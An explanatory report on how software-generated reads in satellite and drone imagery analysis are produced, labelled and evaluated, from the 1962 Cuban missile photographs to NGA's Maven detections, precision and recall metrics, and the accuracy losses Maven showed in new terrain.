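# Machine-Generated Reads in Intelligence Imagery Analysis: Reliability, Manipulation and Verification

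## What it means to read an image, and how machines came to do it

Imagery analysis is the branch of intelligence work that uses satellite and aerial images to establish what is on the ground, where it is and what it is doing. Each answer is called a read. For most of the field's history, people produced every read. Software now produces some of them, and these are machine-generated reads whether or not a person checks them afterwards. Imagery analysis is part of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which combines images with maps and other data tied to places. In the United States, GEOINT is chiefly the responsibility of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the government. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum for defence reporters, that computer vision makes detections and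 sometimes turns them into automatic findings and text. Most of the public record is American, and other countries may well work differently.

Whether anyone should act on such a read depends on what goes into it, which is easier to see in a case where only people examined the images.

### The missiles in Cuba

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane crossed western Cuba at 72,500 feet and took 928 photographs, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017). The next day interpreters at the CIA's National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) examined the photographs and found Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles near the town of San Cristobal.

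The interpreters could compare the new film with earlier photographs. The National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* includes a U-2 photograph of 29 August that shows no construction at San Cristobal, so whatever stood there in October had arrived within weeks. Dino Brugioni, who worked at NPIC during the crisis, explained in Smithsonian Magazine's *Document Deep Dive* that interpreters look for anything alien to the environment. They knew what Cuba's cane fields, railways and baseball diamonds looked like, so Soviet tents and trailers stood out.

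In *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2012), Vincent DiRenzo, who led the team, recalls that the film showed long objects under canvas, which a layman could have taken for almost anything, and that other people needed convincing that they were missiles.

The interpreters measured the objects to identify them. An operator set a crosshair on one end of an object, moved it to the other end, and used the two readings to convert distance on film into distance on the ground. Arthur Lundahl, NPIC's director, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Art Lundahl* (1986) that repeated measurements varied by about half a foot. The objects measured 67 feet. In the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, told President Kennedy that two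 Soviet missiles were possible. One was about 68 feet long and had a range of 630 to 700 miles; the other was 73 feet long and had a range of 1,100. A nose cone would add as much as five feet. If the canvas covered a complete missile, it was the shorter-range one, and if the nose cone was still off, it was probably the other. Whether the canvas covered a nose cone therefore mattered much more than the half-foot measuring error.

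By that evening officials had settled on the longer range. In the transcript of the second meeting, also from the John F. Kennedy Library, General Marshall Carter of the CIA reported a much better read-out of the same film. He thought the missiles were solid-fuelled, with a range of 1,100 miles, mainly because nobody had seen a radar. A later intelligence evaluation, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, supports his estimate of the range, identifying the missile as the SS-4, with a range of 1,020 nautical miles. But he was apparently wrong about the fuel. *Photo Interpretation and the Cuban Crisis* (Anson, 1963) printed the Defense Department's photographs with their captions, and the caption for 14 October points out trailers in an open field nearby carrying oxidizer tanks, which a solid-fuelled missile does not need.

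Then came the question that Kennedy actually cared about, which was whether the missiles could fire. Graybeal thought not yet, though one of them might be ready in two to three hours if the crew had checked everything. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the Soviets would hardly leave nuclear warheads on ground without a fence, and nobody had found a storage site. When he asked about a hardened installation outside Havana, Lundahl replied that he could not vouch for it from photographs alone. (In 1986 Lundahl remembered pointing out warhead vans to Kennedy at this meeting. The transcript has many unintelligible gaps, but it records no such vans, and in it Graybeal reports a hard search that turned up no sign of warheads. I.e. the recollection is probably tidier than the day was.)

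Readiness also changed from one flight to the next. Anson's captions for the second San Cristobal site describe the start of construction on 14 October, a nearly complete site on the 17th and four prepared launch positions by the 22nd. A judgement about what the missile could do was therefore out of date within days, even though its name had not changed.

### Sensors and resolution

The U-2 film was optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight. Optical images look roughly like what the eye sees, but they need daylight and clear air. McNamara's remedy for cloud over Cuba was to repeat the flights until the cameras had covered the whole island.

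Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids that problem. The sensor sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. A computer then combines echoes from successive points along the flight path to produce the detail that a much longer antenna would give. SAR works at night and through cloud. Its images take some getting used to because brightness depends on how a surface returns microwaves: a metal vehicle can glare while a smooth runway looks black. In its technical programme of June 1963, the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1963) expected "little, though spectacular, intelligence" from sensors other than photography. That judgement is now out of date: *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) describes software that uses commercial SAR images to measure floating-roof oil tanks around the world every day.

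Full-motion video comes mostly from drones. It shows movement, which a single image cannot, but it has a narrow view and produces many hours of footage to review.

For a digital image, ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Dividing a length by the ground resolution gives the number of pixels it spans, whether that length is a Cuban trailer, a typical battle tank, or the five-foot difference between the two candidate missiles.

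| Pixel size | Object under canvas, 20.4 m × 2.7 m | Tank, about 7 m × 3.5 m | Difference between the missiles, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 pixels long, under 1 wide | under 1 pixel | invisible |
| 1 m | 20 × 3 pixels | 7 × 3 or 4 pixels | 1 or 2 pixels |
| 30 cm | 68 × 9 pixels | 23 × 12 pixels | 5 pixels |

At 10 metres per pixel, an analyst can make out runways, harbours, large buildings and freshly cleared ground, but a vehicle is lost within a single pixel. At 1 metre, a vehicle appears as a small block whose length and width are clear enough to tell a long trailer from a car. At 30 centimetres, the analyst can begin to distinguish a vehicle's parts, such as a tank's turret and hull. These are rough guides, since haze, shadow and viewing angle can make objects harder to identify at any resolution.

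The Cuban film was close to the bottom row. Lundahl's interview gives a 36-inch lens at 70,000 feet, which makes the scale about 1 to 23,000, and film that resolved better than sixty lines per millimetre. At sixty lines per millimetre, each line covers about 39 centimetres of ground.

### Detection, classification, identification

"Found" can mean detected, classified or identified. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification puts it in a broad category, such as tracked vehicles. Identification gives the specific type, such as a T-72 tank rather than the related but more modern Russian T-90. In Cuba, the interpreters detected long objects under canvas, classified them as missiles on trailers, and had to argue about which type of missile they were.

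How specific a read must be depends on its use. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that "tank or truck" is often enough for analysis, while targeting needs the exact type because the difference has operational, legal and escalation consequences. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that the law of armed conflict requires distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, which he called one of the hardest things in targeting. He tied positive identification to whether the country might later owe somebody an apology. Knowing the exact type helps distinguish combatants from non-combatants but does not settle the question. Many armies own the T-72, including both sides of the war in Ukraine, so even a correct "T-72" leaves open whose tank it is.

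### Ten vehicles

A detector is a model that marks objects in an image and gives each one a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and ignores detections that score below it. Suppose an image covers four square kilometres and contains ten vehicles. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector raises twelve alarms, eight for vehicles and four for sheds or rocks.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 8 of 10. Precision is the share of alarms that mark real objects, here 8 of 12. The false-alarm rate counts alarms where there is no object, here four in four square kilometres, or one per square kilometre. Some testers instead divide the image into cells and measure the share of empty cells with a false alarm. If the image has 400 one-hectare cells and each vehicle is in its own cell, 390 cells are empty and four of those, about 1 per cent,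 have a false alarm.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 12 | 7 |
| Real vehicles among them | 8 | 6 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| False alarms per km² | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Raising the threshold removes three false alarms but also two correct detections. Which setting is better depends on whether missing a vehicle or reporting a false one would do more harm, which cannot be determined from the detector's output.

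A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has checked many detections with that score and found about nine in ten correct. This match between score and outcome is called calibration. A detector that labels a truck as a tank has detected the vehicle but misclassified it, so a recall figure means little unless its publisher states whether it counts detections or correct classifications.

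### From punched tape to Maven

Machines were first used in this work as calculators. *What Size is It?*, Pearse's CIA history of measurement from photographs, dates the agency's first computer to September 1957. After a person had done all the viewing, instruments punched the coordinates onto paper tape and the computer did the geometry.

Interpreting the images was the bottleneck. Lundahl's staff grew from around 60 to about 225 by 1958 and, by his estimate, worked 200,000 hours of overtime in one building. In August 1960, the first successful mission of CORONA, the American film-return satellite, brought back more coverage of the Soviet Union than all previous U-2 flights over the country combined, though at much lower resolution. O'Connor found in declassified files that, within two months, Lundahl was writing to his superior about machines that could separate man-made from natural features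 and eventually locate specific shapes.

In the National Photographic Interpretation Center's 1963 programme, staff explained the motive in terms that could be used today. They described a "performance plateau", with a limited number of trained people spending much of their time on photographs that showed no change or repeated other photographs. The engineers had already built a trial "change detector" that lined up two views of the same area and displayed the differences, which is the first step of the Cuban read. Their modest first goal for automatic recognition was a machine that would scan film quickly and pick out the frames likely to matter, leaving the rest of the work to people.

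Their best hope was the Perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and an ancestor of today's neural networks. It had a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors and connections whose strengths changed with training. In early trials at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, it found every X among printed letters but also flagged many other letters, which in the terms above is perfect recall with poor precision. Another obstacle, in the NPIC staff's view, was that someone had to bring each image to a standard scale and orientation before the machine could use it. NPIC dropped the Perceptron in 1966, which O'Connor blames on slow computers, scarce training images and a lack of storage.

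By the 1980s engineers called the task automatic target recognition. Dudgeon and Lacoss, in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, describe it as the use of computer processing to detect and recognise target signatures in sensor data. Much of this software relied on features its designers chose by hand, such as edges, hot spots or outlines. From the early 1980s the US Army evaluated more than 75 implementations. Pierson calls the results of the 1980s and 1990s brittle, because a change of weather, lighting or terrain could upset them. Bhanu had already asked, in a 1986 survey of the field, whether the image collections behind such systems were representative, independent and large enough. A recogniser can work well in the place where its developers took their images and still fail elsewhere.

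Deep learning removed the need to choose features by hand. A neural network with many layers learns them from labelled examples, given enough examples and fast enough chips, both of which became available around 2010. According to O'Connor, such algorithms still have two limits: they identify only what is already known, and they cannot explain their decisions. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, approaches the first limit differently, arguing that institutions fix the meaning of a target before any person or machine recognises one. It is unclear how much the first limit would have mattered in Cuba. The equipment was familiar and only its location was new, so a detector trained on Soviet launch sites might have marked some of it. Brugioni's search for whatever did not belong is a different task, and change detection does only part of it.

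In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's engineers trained models to detect and label vehicles and other objects in the footage. Pierson attributes the project's success to its focus on one useful function within an existing workflow. She advocates wider adoption and argues that the technology is mature and institutions have been slow to adopt it. She is more cautious when discussing the T-72 and T-90 tanks, noting that fine-grained labels are hard to obtain and that models trained on fixed data go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment. Her claim that the technology is mature is therefore easier to accept for detecting objects than for identifying them.

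In January 2023 the imagery side of Maven moved to NGA, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Whitworth said this was because computer vision needs infrastructure that can handle the volume of data. The resulting program, NGA Maven, supplies detections. The Maven Smart System is separate Palantir software that US forces use to combine detections with other intelligence and plan strikes.

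The argument for automation is still Lundahl's, but the volume of imagery is now larger. NGA says GEOINT data could triple within five to ten years. Pierson writes that sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, though she gives no source. Automation has also added work, because people must label the images that models learn from. Whitworth called this an additional tax on the time of analysts, who were still expected to do their targeting, warning and safety work.

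## How an agency turns an image into a machine-generated report

NGA describes its processing only in outline. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the agency sends data from collection through its models and runs inference, which means applying a trained model to new data, to produce detections. To produce a report, software also has to prepare the image before inference and then turn the detections, which are boxes on pixels, into a statement about a place. NGA's exact settings are not public, but systems of this kind follow much the same steps, and an error at one step often looks normal at the next.

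### From the satellite to the detector

Suppose a satellite photographs a 10-by-10-kilometre square around an army base at 30 centimetres per pixel. If cloud covers half the base, or the trucks left an hour earlier, no later processing can recover what the sensor missed. Readers of the report could then take "no vehicles found" to mean that no vehicles were there. To prevent that, the system has to record which ground the sensor captured and include that record in the report.

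Some recognition may happen before the image reaches the ground. Scolese (2026) said in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, is expanding its use of AI for processing and real-time recognition on board. Pierson wants satellites to filter images as well, so they transmit less. That would save time and bandwidth, but nobody on the ground could check the images a satellite didn't send.

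The next step is geometric correction. A satellite rarely looks straight down, so high ground shifts sideways in the picture. Software moves the pixels to their proper places on the map, using the sensor's position and angle and a model of the terrain's height. If the model's height is wrong by *h*, a point ends up about *h* × tan *θ* from its true position, where *θ* is the viewing angle measured from the vertical. With a height error of 10 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, a truck appears nearly 6 metres from where it stands. The truck still looks normal, so the detector marks it, and the error goes unnoticed until somebody compares the image with surveyed points or another image.

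The corrected scene is about 33,000 pixels wide, far more than a typical detector can process at once. Shrinking it to 1,024 pixels would make each pixel about 10 metres wide, too coarse to show a tank. Software therefore cuts the scene into more than a thousand tiles, each perhaps 1,024 pixels (about 300 metres) a side, and runs the detector on each one. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said that a sought object fills about two hundredths of a per cent of the field of view. A tank fills roughly that share of a single tile, some 276 pixels out of a million, and a share about a thousand times smaller of the whole scene.

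The edge of a tile may cut through an object, so engineers overlap neighbouring tiles to make the object appear whole in one of them. An overlap of 40 metres is enough for a truck but not for a 150-metre warship, which the software may report as two ships or miss entirely.

### Boxes, duplicates and coordinates

The detector draws boxes tile by tile. Many are duplicates, because the tiles overlap and detectors often draw several boxes around one object. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common limit is one half.

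This works badly for long objects parked close together. Suppose two of the canvas-covered objects from Cuba, each 20.4 metres by 2.7, stood side by side, half a metre apart and at 45 degrees to the edges of the image. An upright box around each would be about 16.3 metres square, and the two boxes would overlap by 0.59. The software would delete one box and count one missile. Some detectors avoid this problem by rotating their boxes to fit the object. Otherwise, unless the system keeps the deleted boxes, the later steps have only the wrong count to work with.

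Next the software applies the threshold, which can create false changes at a site that an agency monitors over time. If the threshold is 0.5, a truck that scores 0.55 on a clear day and 0.45 in haze will seem to have driven away, because the record looks the same whether the software missed the truck or the truck left.

Geolocation converts the centre of each remaining box to latitude and longitude. A misplaced box usually does little harm, because three pixels cover less than a metre, but any error from the geometric correction carries over in full. An error of six metres can matter a great deal to somebody aiming a weapon at one house in a row, though it hardly matters to somebody counting trucks at a base. NGA lists automating the geolocation accuracy of detections among its objectives, so this step presumably still needs work.

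### From a detection to a statement

A count of trucks means little until someone compares it with the site's baseline, which is what is normally there. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth's examples of anomalies were a truck in an unexpected location and a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or not busy at all.

Comparison with a baseline catches some earlier errors. For example, a warship reported in a car park should stand out. But comparison tends to hide constant errors. If the detector always mistakes the same shed for a truck, the baseline includes that false truck too, and nobody sees a change. Replacing the model can instead create a false change. Suppose 40 trucks never leave the base and a new model raises recall from 0.8 to 0.9. The reported count rises from 32 to 36, as if four trucks had arrived. Only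 someone who knows that the model changed between the two images can tell what happened.

The system then writes a structured record that other software can search, with fixed fields for details such as the object, place, time and number. If the designers left out a field for the score or the model version, a later reader may be unable to reconstruct it. The record also serves as training data. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described how analysts add their expertise to an image, and NGA structures their observations and feeds them back to the AI systems. This is a sensible way to get labels from experts, but an analyst who accepts a wrong detection may train the next model to repeat it.

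Software can generate text by filling in a template, such as "twelve vehicles, up from eight". Language models can write more freely, but they make errors of their own. The template sentence is easy to read because it leaves out most of what the detector produced. It might omit, for example, that three of the twelve vehicles barely passed the detection threshold, and no later step restores that uncertainty.

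In dissemination, the agency sends the record or the sentence to people and other systems. Either may arrive late, and someone may paste the sentence into another product without its caveats. If the read is wrong, the correction has to reach every copy, which is harder when reads feed into multiple other platforms, as NGA says Maven's detections do.

A contractor can run nearly all of this process. Maxar says it will automate the processing for NGA from image collection through inference to delivery, with results due within hours (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). Its contract is part of Luno, NGA's programme for buying commercial analysis. According to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*, 85 to 90 per cent of Luno contracts so far use some form of AI. How far NGA can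 check the early steps probably depends on what each contract requires the company to hand over besides the detections.

### Who looks next

How much an error matters depends largely on whether a person looks at the image afterwards.

In cueing, the software picks out images for an analyst to examine. Baker said that running computer vision is the first thing that happens to an image, and that it helps analysts know which images to look at. Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's current director, told Congress that analysts use computer vision to triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence rapidly. A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. A missed object is worse, because the analyst may never open that image, and the object won't become a training label either. Analysts can't realistically review all the remaining images by hand. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst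 would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An agency could still have people examine a random sample of the images the software passed over.

Monitoring means watching the same site repeatedly. It is a large part of the purpose of NGA's ASPEN, the Analytic Services Production Environment, a five-year effort to modernise intelligence production that began in May 2023. NGA wants ASPEN to help analysts monitor known behaviour at known locations and search for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. The search is much closer to what Brugioni did with the Cuban film, and much harder to automate. Whitworth told Defense One that ASPEN is "only partially based on AI". Random errors do fairly little harm in monitoring, since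 the next image offers another chance to get the count right. Repeated images do not help with constant errors, as the shed example shows.

The highest-stakes use is feeding a list of targets, and here the two Mavens are easy to confuse. NGA Maven supplies detections, while Palantir's Maven Smart System takes in everything from satellite intelligence to readiness reports and social media posts, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A detection appears on screen as a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects the box, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same software. CSIS also reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours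 of the war in Iran.

The organisational division between the two is less clear. NGA paid Palantir $28 million to give its own analysts wider access to the Maven Smart System, according to Breaking Defense. NGA was also rather late to use its own programme. Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis* reports that an NGA official said in January 2025 that the agency had begun significantly integrating Maven into its own systems only months earlier, although the regional commands had already adopted it widely. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered all oversight of the Maven Smart System, where people act on the detections, to move to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA is still responsible for many of the detections themselves.

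CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels and can do so quickly with the software. It offers evidence that the system speeds up targeting, but none for its conclusion that this happens without any loss of rigour. Whitworth described an Army vision of units making a thousand decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of twenty people shared them equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. That may be enough to look at a clear image of a tank, but it leaves little time for the corroboration from several sources that Whitworth says he looks for. Scolese warned that fusing data from several sources gives answers that are "not always immediately verifiable" and often rest on measurements that nature or an adversary has obscured.

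### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

In the remaining use, nobody reviews the product before it goes out. Whitworth disclosed in June 2025 that NGA was circulating such products in a template it had designed, marked "machine-generated GEOINT". According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, he said NGA uses the template to acknowledge to readers that the product "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could assess the product, perhaps ask further questions, and understand the risk.

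Whitworth said that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the dissemination or the exploitation of the image itself. Exploitation means getting information out of an image, which this report calls the read. The reliability of the read depends on the analyst if an analyst identified the trucks and software only sent out the result, but on the detector if software identified them. The matrix is also hard to reconcile with the phrase about human hands, because a product that an analyst exploited and a machine sent has been touched by a person. Anyone who remembers only the phrase may distrust a human read or, worse, take the matrix for a formality.

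An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software also generates the annotations, using information included with the product. If that information wrongly credits a person with the exploitation, the annotation is presumably wrong too.

It is not publicly known whether the label includes an error rate or a model version. Whitworth mentioned neither, and NGA would not release the label's full text or a picture of the template. As Whitworth described it, the label states which steps a machine performed but gives no quantities. That sounds closer to the ingredient list on a food package than to the detailed nutritional information Breaking Defense compared it to.

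To judge how far to trust a count of "twelve vehicles", a reader would need at least the detector's precision for that kind of vehicle, on that sensor, at the threshold in use. With the model version, the reader could also check whether a change in the count coincided with a change of software. Knowing which model was used is becoming more important as models multiply. Whitworth described an NGA system, GAMBLER, that lets troops in the field train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. NGA has begun to accredit models, but accreditation helps readers of a product only if they can tell which model produced it.

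Someone who receives such a product can ask questions about it, as Whitworth intends. With an ordinary read, they would ask the analyst who looked at the image, but here there is no such analyst, so somebody has to start from the beginning. Pierson notes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations, so even if the label included all the numbers, commanders would have to decide for themselves what to do with a confidence score of 0.7.

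### NGA's figures

The most recent public figures come from the NGA deputy director's written testimony to Congress in March 2026 (Markham, 2026). NGA Maven had over 30,000 active users, up from the 20,000 Whitworth gave in May 2025, and it produced millions of detections. Automated tools did about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. Combatant commands, the US military's regional and functional headquarters, reported that NGA Maven had cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases. All of these figures are self-reported by NGA or the commands that use its products.

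The 30 per cent figure covers workflow tools in general, such as automated change detection and feature extraction, not just NGA Maven. Markham did not say whether it is a share of hours, images or tasks. The figure is compatible with Pierson's view that American imagery analysis still relies mostly on manual work, since "basic" work is presumably the easiest part to automate.

The 80 per cent figure has meant different things. In Whitworth's 2025 keynote it was the reduction in the time lag of running inference. In Defense One it was the reduction in the time between an object appearing and being detected. In Markham's testimony it was the best result the commands reported. These quantities can differ a lot. If an image takes five hours to arrive and the model takes ten minutes to process it, cutting the processing time to two minutes shortens the total wait by less than 3 per cent.

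CSIS estimates that the Maven Smart System has roughly 80,000 users. It started from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applied Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But Whitworth also gave 20,000 that month as the number of NGA Maven users, so the estimate may rest on a count for the wrong system.

None of these figures measures how often the reads are right. The count of millions of detections includes the false ones. NGA credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no test results with the claim.

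The one outside evaluation of the programme was carried out jointly by the inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon, and is summarised in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The inspectors assessed how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and fielded it to the military, and found significant progress on both. They also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities, and recommended that it establish one, with milestones and a plan for sustaining them. The full report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified, so the public cannot know whether the inspectors also tested the accuracy of Maven's detections. Its public listing shows the one recommendation as still open.

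### China, Israel and NATO

Much less is public about other countries. Pierson, drawing on open-source reporting, describes Chinese systems that track vessels across the South China Sea by combining satellite images with ships' identification signals and data from coastal sensors. The systems flag unusual loitering, changes in formation and new construction. She thinks that individual Chinese systems may be less sophisticated than American ones, but that China uses them more widely and deploys them faster, with some loss of transparency.

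In Pierson's account, Israel integrates automated detection closely with operations. The detection systems direct analysts to movement near known infrastructure or changes at suspected facilities, and people then validate the results. She acknowledges that the speed of this process has caused controversy over accountability and harm to civilians. Pierson uses both countries to argue that the United States is adopting computer vision too slowly, so she has some reason to stress what their systems achieve. She gives no error rates for either country's systems.

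As for NATO, CSIS lists allies among the users of the Maven Smart System but does not name them or say whether they also receive NGA Maven's detections.

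## How accurate machine reads are, and why accuracy falls in the field

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), an article by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Other outlets repeat them with small differences. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A summary republished by Nordot gives the task as correctly identifying a tank, and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

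The figures probably come from the corps. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recalls visiting the corps in about 2023 and seeing an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System. Neither summary includes the number of images tested, the sensors that took them or the number of false alarms. The figures also describe software more than two years old, so they are better evidence of Maven's starting point than of its current performance.

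The human figure is a little puzzling, since Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The corps may have produced its own later.

Even if both numbers are right, the software may find more tanks than the analysts. Suppose 1,000 images each show one tank, and the analysts have time for only 100. At 84 per cent, they find 84 tanks. Software that searches all 1,000 images at 60 per cent finds 600, although somebody has to separate them from the false alarms. Members of the Maven team made much the same argument to Manson. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, also argues that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

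Earlier figures conflict more sharply. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book on Maven in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the special operators who first received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

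A detector can find most of its targets even if most of its alarms are false. One that finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also marks 90 rocks and sheds as vehicles has a recall of 80 per cent, yet 90 of its 170 alarms, or 53 per cent, are false. An official who quotes the recall and an operator who complains about the false alarms may be describing the same software.

NGA claims that Maven's models "meet or exceed" human performance but doesn't specify which of these quantities it means. No publicly available figure from 2025 or 2026 supports the claim. When Whitworth discussed a report card for NGA's AI with The Cipher Brief, he said the best measure of a year was how quickly the agency ran inference. Bredenkamp's April 2026 testimony includes no accuracy figure. Expectations are high. In USGIF's *NGA’s Mark Munsell Envisions Accuracy with Artificial Intelligence*, Munsell, who headed NGA's data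 directorate, compares them to those for a precision-guided munition.

NGA has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since a table of recall by vehicle type would show an adversary which vehicles the software tends to miss. The claim may well hold for common objects in clear images, but Manson's reporting suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere. She told The Wire China that accuracy on Chinese vessels is still lower than anyone would want, even though the United States has collected an enormous amount of data on them since 2023.

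### How testers score a detector

Testers usually score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by a person, using the same overlap measure that software uses to remove duplicates. Under a common rule, a detector's box is correct if the overlap is at least 0.5 and the class is right.

At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank fills a box of about 23 by 12 pixels, or 276 pixels. Suppose the detector draws a box of the same size but places it 4 pixels too far along the tank and 2 pixels to the side. The two boxes share 19 × 10 = 190 pixels and together cover 276 + 276 − 190 = 362, so the overlap is 190 / 362 = 0.52 and the detection counts. If the box moves one more pixel along the tank, the overlap falls to 180 / 372 = 0.48. The tester now records a missed tank and a false alarm, although the box has moved only 30 centimetres and an analyst would find the tank just as easily.

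The same error of 5 pixels by 2 reduces the overlap much less for larger objects. For a warship 150 metres long and 18 metres wide, the overlap is still 0.92. A low score on small vehicles can therefore mean either that the detector misses them or that it draws its boxes loosely. Loose boxes matter much less than misses to somebody who only wants to know whether a tank is there.

The next problem is the threshold. Recall and precision both change with it, so researchers usually report average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The tester ranks the detections by confidence score and works down the list, noting the precision each time a correct detection appears. Suppose an image contains five tanks and the detector raises seven alarms:

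| Rank by score | Real tank? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 |
| 7 | yes | 0.57 |

The fifth tank, which the detector never finds, contributes zero, so average precision is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0) / 5 = 0.66. Many benchmarks smooth the precision values first, which changes the result slightly. If the same seven alarms were ranked with the three false ones first, average precision would drop to 0.34.

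Average precision is higher when a detector ranks real objects above false ones, which makes it useful for comparing models. But the person who receives a report sees the result at one threshold, where the model with the higher average precision can perform worse. A score of 0.66 also doesn't mean that the detector is right 66 per cent of the time.

When a detector covers several classes of object, researchers compute its average precision for each class and take the mean. This can hide a failure on the class that matters most. If a detector scores 0.80 on nine common classes and 0.10 on mobile missile launchers, its mean is 0.73. Pooling all objects can hide the failure even more. In a test with 9,980 ordinary vehicles and 20 launchers, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the vehicles and none of the launchers has an overall recall of 0.90.

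Public data have the same imbalance. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) published *xView*, a collection of satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel with more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes. Most of the objects are buildings and small cars, while some classes of vehicle are rare. The best of the simple detectors they trained reached a mean average precision of only about 0.26. Detectors have improved since then, but a mean across all the classes is still a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them.

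A detector's accuracy on a rare class is also hard to measure. If it finds 16 of 20 launchers, its measured recall is 80 per cent, but with so few examples the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. An agency needs more images of launchers to narrow that range, and these are hard to get when a country has few launchers and good reasons to hide them.

### Why a detector fails somewhere new

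A test score applies to images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is used on and those it learned from. The model has learned which pixel patterns went with the label "tank" in its training images, and some of those patterns may be specific to where the images were taken, such as a dark shape on pale sand.

Maven's accuracy fell twice when it was used in new conditions. Much of its early training video came from drones over the Middle East. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, Manson told The Wire China, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores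 fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

To fix the problem, the United States collected more satellite images, including images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how staff called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to demand better algorithms, which were retrained overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. Kraus writes that by May, after fixing early technical problems, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. That shows the system had become useful, but not how many of its detections were correct.

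A score that recovers after retraining can overstate how well a model finds tanks in Ukraine generally. A model trained on images of a tank column will probably do well on other images of the same column, with the same road, light and vehicles. To measure its general ability, testers need to use images from places and days that were absent from training.

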